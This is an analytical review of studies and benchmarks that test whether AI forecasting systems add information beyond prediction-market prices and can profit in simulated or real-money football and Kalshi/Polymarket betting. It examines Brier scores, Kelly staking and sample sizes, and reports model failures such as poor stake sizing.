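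Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The cut came, and a contract bought at 92 cents would have returned 8.7%. But betting on a 100% forecast is dangerous, because Kelly staking would put the bettor's entire fund on it, and a single wrong forecast would lose it all.

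Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) makes a larger comparison with market prices but includes no AI forecasts. By Good Judgment's own scoring, the superforecasters' average Brier score across 16 races on the day before the election was 0.086, and Polymarket's was 0.101. These figures assumed that the Democrat would win Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters stayed ahead under either result. They also gave higher chances than Polymarket did to the Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, so a single nationwide underestimate of Democrats in Polymarket's prices could explain much of the lead.

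In Kansas, the expected profit from following the superforecasters depended on when someone bet. On 26 October they gave the Democrat a 52% chance, while Polymarket's price implied 38%. If their estimate was right, a buyer at that price could expect a 37% profit before costs. By 2 November they had moved to 55% and the market to 53%, which cut the expected profit to about 4%.

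## Whether models add information beyond the price they are shown

A model that repeats the market price gets a good Brier score but is useless to a bettor, who can already see the price. Many tests of language models put the price in the prompt, so a good score may come from copying it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) gives an example from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. On market questions, the best of 130 model set-ups was GPT-4o with the price in its prompt. Its Brier score was 0.100, worse than the 0.069 for the price alone. Of the top 15 set-ups, 14 were given the price.

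### Subtracting the market's score

An obvious remedy is to give each model credit only for its improvement on the market, by subtracting its Brier score from the market's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, call the difference the Alpha Score. If every model answers the same *N* questions, the score for model *f* is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_{f,i}-y_i)^2 = B_{\text{market}}-B_f.$$

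Here *c* is the price, *p* is the model's forecast and *y* is the outcome. The market's score is the same for every model, so subtracting each model's score from it leaves the ranking unchanged. In the July 2024 round, GPT-4o still comes first, at about −0.03, and a GPT-4 Turbo set-up second, at about −0.04.

The models' ranking changes if they answer different questions, but only because some get easier ones. Vaticinus Research shows that the usual statistical adjustment for question difficulty gives the same ranking with or without the subtraction.

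The sign of the difference is still useful. A positive score means the model was more accurate than the price, and an exact copy of the price scores zero. All 130 set-ups in that round scored below zero. But a negative score doesn't show that a model adds no information, because a forecast can be less accurate than the price and still contain information that the price lacks.

### Adding the forecast to the price

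Suppose 100 contracts all cost 70 cents and 70 of them pay out. Model A copies the price and forecasts 70% every time. Model B forecasts 50% for 50 of the contracts, of which 40 pay out, and 30% for the other 50, of which 30 pay out. B's forecasts are far too low, so its Brier score is 0.29, worse than A's 0.21.

B is nevertheless more useful to a bettor who knows its record, because its forecasts add information to the price and A's do not. When B's forecast is 50%, the true chance of "Yes" is 80%, so buying "Yes" at 70 cents earns 14% on average. When B's forecast is 30%, the true chance of "Yes" is 60%, so buying "No" at 30 cents earns 33% on average. Combining B's forecasts with the price gives forecasts of 80% and 60%, with a Brier score of 0.20.

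To test for this kind of information, researchers fit a formula similar to the one Benter used to blend his model with the public's odds:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+g\,\ln\frac{m}{1-m},$$

where *c* is the price, *m* is the model's forecast and *q* is the combined probability. They then fit it again without the model's term. The resulting difference in average log loss is the incremental log-likelihood, the amount that the model's forecast improves the prediction once the price is known. Its unit is the nat, which is simply the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. In the example, the log loss is 0.611 with the price alone and 0.587 with B's answers included, so B adds 0.024 nats per question.

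If the price is well calibrated, the growth identity implies that a Kelly bettor who uses the combined forecast would grow their bankroll by an average of about 2.4% per bet, before costs.

The weight on the model's forecast, *g*, is hard to estimate when the model stays close to the price, because the two terms are then nearly the same number and the fit can't determine how to divide the weight between them. Vaticinus Research split each round's questions in half at random and ranked the models by *g* on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. Rankings by incremental log-likelihood were even less stable, at 0.09, so that measure can be used to describe a large group of models but not to identify the best one.

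This measure also leaves out a model's skill at correcting prices that are consistently too close to 50%, a pattern Le found in politics. The formula without the model already makes that correction, so a model that did nothing else would add zero nats, although a bettor could profit from the correction.

### ForecastBench entries against the price

In an August forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench entries with the market price on 423,396 resolved forecasts. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

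The correction matters because, with so many tests, some entries will beat the market by luck. About 90 of the 527 had scores close enough to the market's that their true advantage could be zero. An ordinary 95% test would put about two of those 90 ahead by chance, and two came out ahead. They were the superforecasters' median forecast and a May 2026 entry from Cassi AI, the company that led ForecastBench's comparison with superforecasters.

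Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. Testing one forecaster chosen in advance gives a single chance of a false result, instead of the many that come from searching through 527.

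This argument works well for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human standard before any of the questions resolved, but it is weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to Cassi's system in July because it had scored well on market questions, and those results probably overlap heavily with the ones in the August test. Choosing the top entry from a leaderboard and then testing it on the same results is still a search, even if different people do the choosing and the testing, but a test on new questions would settle the matter.

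ForecastBench also uses two prices. The prompt contains the price from ten days before the forecasting deadline, but the scoring uses the price on the deadline, which is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the newer price. A model that copied the price in its prompt would score about 0.008 worse than the newer price and might be among the 442.

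The choice of comparison price doesn't seem to change the overall result. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 239 scored no better than the newer price, and 204 scored no better than the price in the prompt. About three-quarters of the entries would therefore have done at least as well by copying the price in the prompt.

### What the price is worth to a model

The leaderboard reports scores on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The table gives the values that Dominus reports for market questions in August 2026, with the equivalent Brier scores in the last column.

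| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Exact copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Price on the deadline | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

ForecastBench runs the baseline models itself, on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, they did little better than answering 50% every time. With it, they did much better, but they would have been more accurate still if they had just repeated it, because on average their forecasts got worse when their own reasoning moved them away from the price.

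These models lack the tools of the leading entries, so a chatbot that can search the web might score well above 51.5 without seeing a price. The index values apply only to that date. The superforecasters' forecasts did not change, but their index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions was for the market.

Some leading entries stay very close to the price. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of questions, and another on 58%. This doesn't prove that they copied the price, because half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where two sensible forecasters will often agree, and the entrants haven't published their prompts. The superforecasters saw the price too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

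### A thousandth of a nat

Vaticinus Research measured the incremental log-likelihood of ForecastBench's regularly tested models over 25 rounds, from July 2024 to May 2026. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations, and made 370,972 forecasts that have resolved. On average, they added 0.0012 nats beyond the price. An ideal Kelly bettor would gain about 0.1% per bet from that, which a one-cent fee would more than offset.

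Most of the unadjusted figure of 0.0046 nats arose because adding any variable to a formula, even random numbers, slightly improves its fit to past data. With *N* questions, the expected improvement from a useless variable is 1/(2*N*) nats, or 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50. The later rounds had fewer resolved questions, so this effect inflated the newest models' figures the most. After the researchers subtracted the expected improvement, newer models added no more than older ones.

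A near-zero result could also mean nobody can add information to these prices. To check, the researchers applied the same method to 23 superforecasters from the July 2024 round, the only one with published human forecasts. The superforecasters added an average of 0.091 nats each, equivalent to growth of about 9% per bet.

This comparison is much weaker than the result for the models. The 23 people answered only 56 different questions between them, about 28 each. When the researchers scored both groups on those 56 questions, the superforecasters led by 0.087 nats, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.177. The headline ratio of 75 to one also depends on dividing by a number very close to zero.

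The age of the price may have helped the superforecasters as well. Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on the 56 questions, while Dominus gives the deadline price a score of 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round. The gap suggests that the preprint used the older price from the prompts. If so, the superforecasters, unlike models without search, could use up to ten days of news that the price did not reflect. That news can't explain the superforecasters' whole lead, though, because their median also beat the deadline price.

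The preprint's authors disclose that they develop forecasting systems, and Vaticinus promotes its own prediction engine, Vati, on a home page that cites the preprint. This gives them a commercial interest in the finding that general-purpose models add little to a price. However, the data are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculations, and the finding fits Dominus' results on much of the same data.

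The preprint also compares 46 pairs of set-ups that ForecastBench ran, which differed only in whether the prompt included the price. Including it typically improved the Brier score by 0.033. But the models' contribution beyond the price stayed near zero in both conditions (0.0008 nats without the price in the prompt and 0.0028 with it, before the adjustment), so the improvement came from information the user already had.

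Systems submitted by outside teams, many of which do their own web research, did slightly better, at 0.0040 nats. The researchers treat this only as a hint, because the advantage disappears when the best round is excluded.

### A system that improved on the price

The best evidence that an AI system can add information beyond the market price comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a search-based system developed at the investment firm Bridgewater. For each question, several AI agents search the news independently, choosing each query based on what they have already found. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among the agents and searches further to resolve them. Finally, a formula moves the resulting probability away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

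The researchers tested the system on 322 markets about politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, with forecasts at five dates for each. The market forecast better, with a Brier score of 0.111 against the system's 0.126. The weighted average of the two that best predicted the outcomes put 67% of the weight on the price and 33% on the system. It scored 0.106, better than either alone. If the price were 70% and the system's forecast 40%, for example, the combined forecast would be about 60%.

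The confidence interval for the system's weight ran from 12% to 47%, which excludes zero. But the 1,610 forecasts share only 322 outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than 1,610 independent forecasts would be. The sample also excludes sport, so it doesn't show whether the system could improve on football odds.

Leakage is a particular concern here because the system searched the web after the markets had resolved, and the outcome is the most valuable information a past price lacks. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the forecast date. On ForecastBench questions, removing every suspicious response changed the Brier score by only 0.0002, but the researchers don't report the same check for the 322 markets.

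A live test in August 2025 avoided the problem. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 without seeing any prices, and the market scored 0.111. The researchers acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to tell which was more accurate.

These results are compatible with the near-zero average for ForecastBench's regular models, since most of those models produce a single forecast with limited or no search. The results suggest that searching and combining forecasts may matter more than the underlying model.

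### With and without news and prices

Researchers can also give the same model different information and see which information improves its forecasts. Alur and colleagues did this on 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets.

| Information | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Model with price only | 0.103 |
| Price alone, without a model | 0.096 |
| Model with search only | 0.085 |
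| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model's forecasts were less accurate than the price it was shown, as were those of ForecastBench's baseline models. With search, the model beat the price even when it couldn't see it. On these questions, the best weighted average gave the system 87% of the weight and the price 14% (the figures are rounded). The system's score there was the 0.075 in the last row, so its forecast had already taken the price into account, and the low weight on the price doesn't show that the price was almost redundant.

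Yang and colleagues, who developed Prophet Arena, compared the same four conditions on 100 Kalshi events and found a different pattern. Models did best with both news and prices and worst with neither, but they did almost as well with prices alone. They report that adding news mainly made the models' scores more consistent with each other. News helped more in politics than in sport or entertainment.

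A football match from June 2025 shows why news may add so little. The market gave Real Madrid about a 74% chance of beating the Saudi club Al Hilal, and every model received the same ten articles. GPT-4o lowered Madrid's chance to 70%, citing line-up problems and a new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it to 79%, citing Madrid's quality and an injury to Al Hilal's top scorer as more important. The sports press had reported all of this before the match, so traders had probably already allowed for it. The two models moved in opposite directions, so at most one can have improved on the price.

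Several differences between the studies could explain why search helped Alur and colleagues' system more. Their agents chose their own searches, while Prophet Arena's models received a fixed set of extracts. Their questions had also already resolved, so searches could have revealed the outcomes, whereas Prophet Arena's questions were still open. A bettor who asks a chatbot about an upcoming match is closer to the Prophet Arena setting, where most events were sporting and the outcomes were not yet known.

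### How many questions a small edge needs

Most of these comparisons involve differences of 0.02 or less in the Brier score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many questions a researcher needs to detect such differences. On a single question with a true chance of *t*, the difference between the market's score and the model's has a variance of

$$4t(1-t)(p-c)^2.$$

If the model copies the price, this is zero, and the question provides no information about the model's skill. The further the model departs from the price, the more luck affects the result. For a true advantage of Δ, a test with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of success needs about

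$$N=\frac{6.2\times 4t(1-t)(p-c)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

questions. The table assumes events with a 50% chance and forecasts that differ from the price by 15 percentage points.

| True advantage in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. Under the same assumptions, confirming GPT-5's 0.003 lead over the market in Prophet Arena would take about 15,500 questions. If GPT-5 typically stayed within five points of the price, about 1,700 would be enough. Confirming the AIA Forecaster's 0.011 lead in its live test would take about 1,200 markets rather than 64.

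The formula assumes the questions are independent, so a test with several contracts on the same event needs more questions than the table lists.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also ran a simulation in which they knew how skilled each forecaster was. Their leaderboard uses the names of real models as placeholders, so its results don't measure those models. Three of the simulated forecasters based their answers on the true probabilities rather than the price. After about 350 questions each, they were ahead of the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the leads was statistically significant. A real benchmark of this size could therefore fail to detect a model's advantage over the market.

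Testing for added information can require fewer questions than testing for a better Brier score. Suppose a model correctly gives a 55% chance to events that the market prices at 50 cents. To show that the model's Brier score is better than the market's, a researcher has to show that the events happen more than 52.5% of the time, the rate at which forecasts of 50% and 55% score equally. That takes about 2,450 questions. To show that the model adds information, the researcher only has to show that the events happen more than 50% of the time, which is enough to make "Yes" worth buying before fees. That takes about 620 questions. A bettor who received one such tip a day would need about 20 months of results to distinguish the model's skill from luck.

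## Betting and trading trials with simulated money

In a betting trial, a model receives a fund and decides which bets to take and how much to stake. This tests decisions that a Brier score leaves out, since a model can forecast well and still accept bad prices or bet too much. But luck affects the result more, because a few large stakes can decide it. Even when every forecast counts equally, detecting a small edge takes hundreds or thousands of questions.

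### KellyBench

KellyBench, built by Grady and colleagues, replays the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, the top division of English football. A model starts with £220 and works through 120 matchdays. On each matchday, it sees the closing odds and can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether the match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It then receives the results and new player statistics. The model can write and run its own forecasting programs on match data since 1993, but it can't search the web. It has to place at least one bet per matchday, which can be as small as a penny.

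With an overround of 5.3%, bets chosen at random lose about 5% of the money staked. The table shows how five models did in five runs each. "Return" here means the change in a model's fund over the season.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
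| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and luck could explain all three. GPT-5.4's best run finished with about £295. Late in the season, after losing ten bets in a row, the model staked £8.64 at odds of 10.00 on a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa, and the bet paid £86.40. Without that payout, and with the same bets afterwards, the run would have ended at a loss, with about £209.

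GPT-5.4 made an average of 115 bets per run, a count that seems to leave out token bets. If all were at odds of 2.00 with equal stakes, luck could move the average profit per pound staked by about 18 pence either way. Someone with an expected loss of 5% per bet would still be ahead after 115 such bets about 30% of the time.

The five runs of each model also cover the same season, so they are much weaker evidence than five separate seasons would be. Grady and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude. When they resampled Claude's daily results to simulate other possible seasons, about a third of those seasons ended in profit.

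The season ended before the models' training cutoffs, so their training data could have included the results. This leakage can't explain their losses, because knowing the results would have helped them. GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it remembered Manchester City beating Burnley 3–0, but it still followed its statistical model, as the instructions required.

The test is hard in other ways, however. Closing odds can reflect the starting line-ups, which the models don't see before they bet. The models also have to accept one bookmaker's price, whereas a real bettor can look for the best price among several bookmakers.

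### Bad forecasts and bad stakes

The last column of the table compares the models' forecasts with the market's on the bets they placed, and all five models did worse. Under the growth identity, a bettor with GPT-5.4's gap of 0.016 who used full Kelly staking would have roughly 16% of the starting money left after 115 bets, even without a bookmaker's margin. GPT-5.4 kept 92% because it staked much less than full Kelly staking would require.

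Part of this gap comes from the selection effect. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that its forecasting program had a log loss of 0.974, compared with 0.971 for the closing odds. A program can be that close to the market overall and still do much worse on the matches where the two disagree, which are the matches it bets on. GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no edge and bet a penny on 60% of the matchdays. This was probably the best decision any model made in the benchmark.

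Claude's first bets in one of its runs were much less cautious. Burnley, who had just won promotion, were at home to the champions, Manchester City. The odds on Burnley were 8.00, which implies a 12.5% chance, but Claude's program estimated 40.1%, which gave the bet an apparent expected value of +221%. Claude staked £17 on Burnley, £6 on the draw and £5 on fewer than 2.5 goals. It lost all £28, or 13% of its fund, on the first day.

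Almost every model struggled with promoted clubs because they had little or no recent Premier League record. Luton had none in the data. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for handling such clubs. After the Burnley match, Claude rebuilt its program to blend its own estimates with the odds, much as Benter did for horse racing, and its fund recovered from a low of £135 to £219.

Many models also staked badly. Nine runs used neither Kelly staking nor any other principled rule, and in seven the model wrote Kelly code but never used it when placing bets. One Gemini run staked 38% of its fund on 13 bets on the second matchday. Another loosened its own rule until it accepted bets with an expected value as low as −10%.

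KellyBench can't show how much of the loss came from poor forecasts rather than poor staking, because the models with the worst forecasts also tended to manage their money worst. Smaller stakes would have prevented most of the bankruptcies, but no staking rule can make a series of bets with negative expected value profitable.

*Beyond Forecasting* provides a cleaner test by changing only the betting rule and keeping the forecasts fixed. It uses archived forecasts that its trading agent, Raven-Agent, made on Polymarket.

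| Betting rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every apparent edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| Same trades, stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on edges above five points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that pass the agent's risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Trades that pass the checks, quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | +15.9% |

Betting more on the larger apparent edges made the loss five times worse, which suggests that the largest edges were mostly errors. The risk checks reduced the loss by removing trades with out-of-date prices, low confidence or too few contracts on offer.

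The profit in the last row is less convincing. It comes from the same number of trades as the row above, with the money divided differently, so it could be the result of a few large stakes that happened to win. The forecasts behind it were also poor, with a Brier score of 0.329 across the archive, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

### A bet of 98% by mistake

In one run, Kimi K2.5 lost all its simulated money without deciding to take a risk. It had written a correct quarter-Kelly function and a forecasting program with 18 inputs, but it never ran the program to choose its bets. As the session grew longer, it began to send badly formatted commands. Its reasoning included the line "bro, you seeing this?" while it sent the same meaningless fragment about 50 times in a row.

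Then a malformed command went through as a bet of £251, or 98% of the fund, on Burnley against Luton. Those figures imply that Kimi had about £256 at the time, so it was roughly 16% ahead. The run ended in bankruptcy.

Quarter-Kelly never stakes more than 25% of a fund on one bet, so the function Kimi had written would have prevented this if Kimi had used it to size its bets. Grady and colleagues' betting software accepted any stake up to the whole fund. A lower limit would also have prevented this, and would have stopped another Kimi run from staking everything on its final bet after deliberately overriding its own Kelly calculation.

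### Whether people do better

Grady and colleagues argue that the models systematically underperform humans. They asked two people to each spend a week on the same task. One, who had two years' experience building football models, gained 5.1%. The other, a deep-learning researcher with no betting background, lost 4.3%. Both did better than GPT-5.4, which lost 7.9% on average.

This comparison between people and models is weak evidence because it sets one result per person against averages over five runs. Three model runs made several times as much as the better human. The football modeller placed only 39 bets and had a 38% chance of losing money, according to the strategy's own probabilities. The two people also did their work after the season's results were public.

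The paper contradicts itself about a third comparison, with a statistical football model that Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles published in 1997. It reports at one point that this model beat every language model, but in its figures the Dixon–Coles model lost 15.4%, worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude but better than the other three.

The stronger argument for the humans is their methods. Experts from betting funds drew up a 52-point checklist of good practice, such as using fractional Kelly and allowing for promoted teams. The football modeller scored 73% on it, and Claude, the best of the models, scored 26.5%. The modeller designed about 260 statistical inputs but applied strict criteria and kept fewer than ten. Several of the inputs had worked well for a few seasons and then failed in the final test. The models made little use of the detailed player data. A checklist written by betting professionals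 favours someone who works as they do, but runs that scored higher on it tended to lose less money and went bankrupt less often.

When the researchers showed Claude the checklist, its average return over three runs was −0.7%. Three runs are too few to establish an improvement, but the result suggests that Claude could carry out better strategies than the ones it chose. Giving it more than 30 research papers on sports betting did not help. Grady and colleagues estimate that one run with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000, far more than the £220 at stake, which helps explain why they did not run more seasons.

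GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average results. Their developers have since replaced both models, and newer versions took part in a live test at the 2026 World Cup.

### Four agents at the World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* describes WC2026-Agents, a benchmark in which four chatbots forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About 24 hours before each match, each chatbot searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and either bet up to $100 in virtual money or declined to bet. The benchmark used the ordinary consumer versions of the chatbots, so the test resembles what a fan would do.

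The Brier scores in the table use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
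| $100 on the market favourite | 0.4688 | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

No chatbot had a better Brier score than the market, but Claude was only 0.0017 behind. That gap is too small over 104 matches to show which was the better forecaster. In the 32 knockout matches, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all scored slightly better than the market, by 0.002 to 0.006, but these differences are equally inconclusive.

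The four chatbots named the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. Gemini mentioned betting odds in only 12% of its explanations, but it may have reached similar probabilities from team form and injuries, which bookmakers also use.

The chatbots picked almost the same winners, so their returns differed mainly because of the prices they accepted and the amounts they staked. Claude was the only one to lose money overall, because it often bet against the market.

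Betting $100 on every favourite earned more than any chatbot did, but only because it staked more, and its return per dollar was about the same as Grok's. Neither return is good evidence of a profitable method, because favourites won unusually often. Those with an implied probability of about 62% won 78% of the time. If a typical favourite has a 60% chance of winning and odds of 1.60, luck can move the return on 104 equal bets by about 15 percentage points either way. A strategy that loses 4% on average could therefore make 10% in one tournament.

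The odds used may also have made the chatbots' results look better than they should have. The researchers settled bets mostly at one bookmaker's opening odds, but the chatbots made their forecasts a day before each match and could use news that appeared after those odds were set. A real bettor would have had to accept the odds available when the forecast was made.

The paper describes Grok's staking as "Kelly-like", but the figures only weakly support this. Grok's stakes correlated at 0.85 with its confidence that the pick would win, but at only 0.13 with its apparent edge over the market. Kelly stakes rise with confidence if the edge stays the same, but a bettor who follows confidence alone puts large sums on strong favourites whether or not they are good value. Claude's stakes had a slightly negative correlation with its confidence, because it staked more on its bets against the market.

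### Thirteen systems and the same favourites

A second World Cup study, *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), tested more systems, 13 from at least eight developers, but involved no betting. Some systems searched the web, while others received a prepared package of news, statistics and odds. The table shows how often some of these systems, and three other forecasters, picked the correct result.

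| Forecaster | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 with search | 70.7% |
| Human fans' most common pick | 69.7% |
| BetVictor, a bookmaker | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 68.0% |
| Polymarket | 65.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 58.6% |

Claude's lead over BetVictor is 2.4 percentage points, or two or three matches. BetVictor's lead over Polymarket is larger, although both prices reflect much the same public information, so the comparison is not good evidence that Claude's forecasts were better informed than the market's prices. Wang and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the forecasts were made at different times and don't all cover the same matches.

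Accuracy also depended heavily on how one-sided the matches were. The systems were right about 76% of the time when the market gave one result at least a 65% chance, and 55% of the time when it gave no result more than a 50% chance. A chatbot that answers only questions about strong favourites will therefore look accurate, even if it recommends betting at bad prices every time.

The systems often failed together, so a second chatbot is a poor check on the first. Before the tournament, all 13 chose the same four semi-finalists and missed England. All 13 also predicted that Spain would beat Cape Verde by 3–0 or 4–0, and the match ended 0–0. That result does not make their forecasts unreasonable, since the market gave Spain an 89% chance of winning.

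*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with almost the same name, reached a similar conclusion. It tested six models with web search on every match and found that they agreed with each other far more often than they were right, so a majority vote added nothing. Pooling forecasts helps when the forecasters make different mistakes, and these models mostly made the same ones. Someone who asks four chatbots and backs the team that all of them name has usually just picked the market favourite, at a price that already reflects its chances.

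### Trading against recorded order books

A football bettor in these simulations always gets the quoted odds, but on an exchange the price depends on how many contracts other traders are offering. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) accounted for this by recording Polymarket's order books, the lists of available offers, between 6 and 12 February 2026. It then simulated trades by seven models on about 5,100 markets that had resolved by 21 February.

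Each model received the prices and recent news and could skip any market. To trade, it had to output a confidence of at least 0.6. The simulation staked $10 times that confidence, buying the cheapest contracts on offer until the stake was spent.

| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 86% | +17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 86% | +6.2% |
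| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 87% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | 84% | −11.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 86% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 84% | −17.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | 81% | −25.2% |

Stated confidence barely distinguished good models from bad ones. It averaged between 81% and 87% for every model, while the share of correct picks ranged from 43% to 75%. Accuracy did not reliably predict profit either, because the profit on a correct pick depends on its price. Gemini was right more often than MiMo but earned less, and Trinity was right less often than GPT-OSS but lost less.

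The two profits are fragile because they depend on a few trades that returned more than 1,000%. A return that large requires a price below about 9 cents, so the model had to assign a probability of at least 60% to an outcome that the market price implied was very unlikely. Most such forecasts should be wrong, but the gain from one correct forecast can cover many losses.

Cheng and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio for each model, here the average return per trade divided by the standard deviation of those returns. MiMo's ratio was 0.02 and Gemini's was 0.01. Even a model that traded in all 5,100 markets would need a ratio of about 0.027 to distinguish its profit from luck, and the threshold is higher in practice because trades on the same event are not independent. The losses of Grok, GPT-OSS and MiniMax are much better established, with ratios from −0.17 to −0.22.

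The profits also shrank with larger stakes. When Cheng and colleagues raised the base stake from $10 towards $1,000, the models used up the cheapest offers and had to buy at worse prices. Gemini's advantage gradually disappeared, while MiMo's lasted until about $500, then shrank too. The paper nevertheless reports an annual yield of 4,067% for MiMo, which assumes that a trader could keep finding equally good trades throughout the year.

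*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) describes a similar simulator for Kalshi that adds trading fees. It replays recorded orders from four sets of markets in cryptocurrency, weather and sport. The paper reports that a trader who ignores costs can do badly because of fees and losing contracts. The only language model tested was the small GPT-4.1-nano, so the results give little evidence about how leading models would perform.

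### Real money

In the largest real-money trial, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each started with $10,000 and traded on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, and no human approved individual trades. All six lost at least 16%.

| Model | Trades | Settled positions won | Return by 14 February | Return by 9 March |
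|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −7.2% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | 51.9% | −4.4% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −11.9% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −7.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −25.3% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −26.8% | −30.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better results came mainly from accurate first predictions. The two least accurate models lost the most, which fits this conclusion, but GLM-4.7 lost the least while winning fewer than a third of its settled positions. Six models are too few to confirm the conclusion or rule it out. The number of searches had no clear relationship with returns, so more research did not seem to help.

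Trading costs probably account for part of the losses. The gap between buying and selling prices was often two to five cents, and the models sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before the outcome was known. A trader who buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses 4%. A trader who did this five times with a whole account would lose about 18%, even with forecasts as good as the market's.

The researchers offered only 29 series of markets, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were about the weather. The six accounts are therefore not independent tests. The trial mostly tested temperature and snowfall forecasts, and doesn't show how the models would do on football or elections.

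Grok 4.20's account shows how much a trial's end date can affect its result. On 6 February the account was up 15.5%, after 17 days of successful weather and financial forecasts. On 11 February it lost 9% in about five hours, when several related positions settled against it. If the trial had ended on 6 February, the paper would have reported a profit instead of a 20% loss.

From 9 February the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose any market, and lost 1.1% on average. They may have kept losses small by choosing better markets, or simply by trading less. One of the six made no trades, and Grok 4.20 made 18. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a 22.6% loss on Kalshi over the same four weeks. The Kalshi figure looks too high, because the account values in the table imply a fall of about 12% after 14 February.

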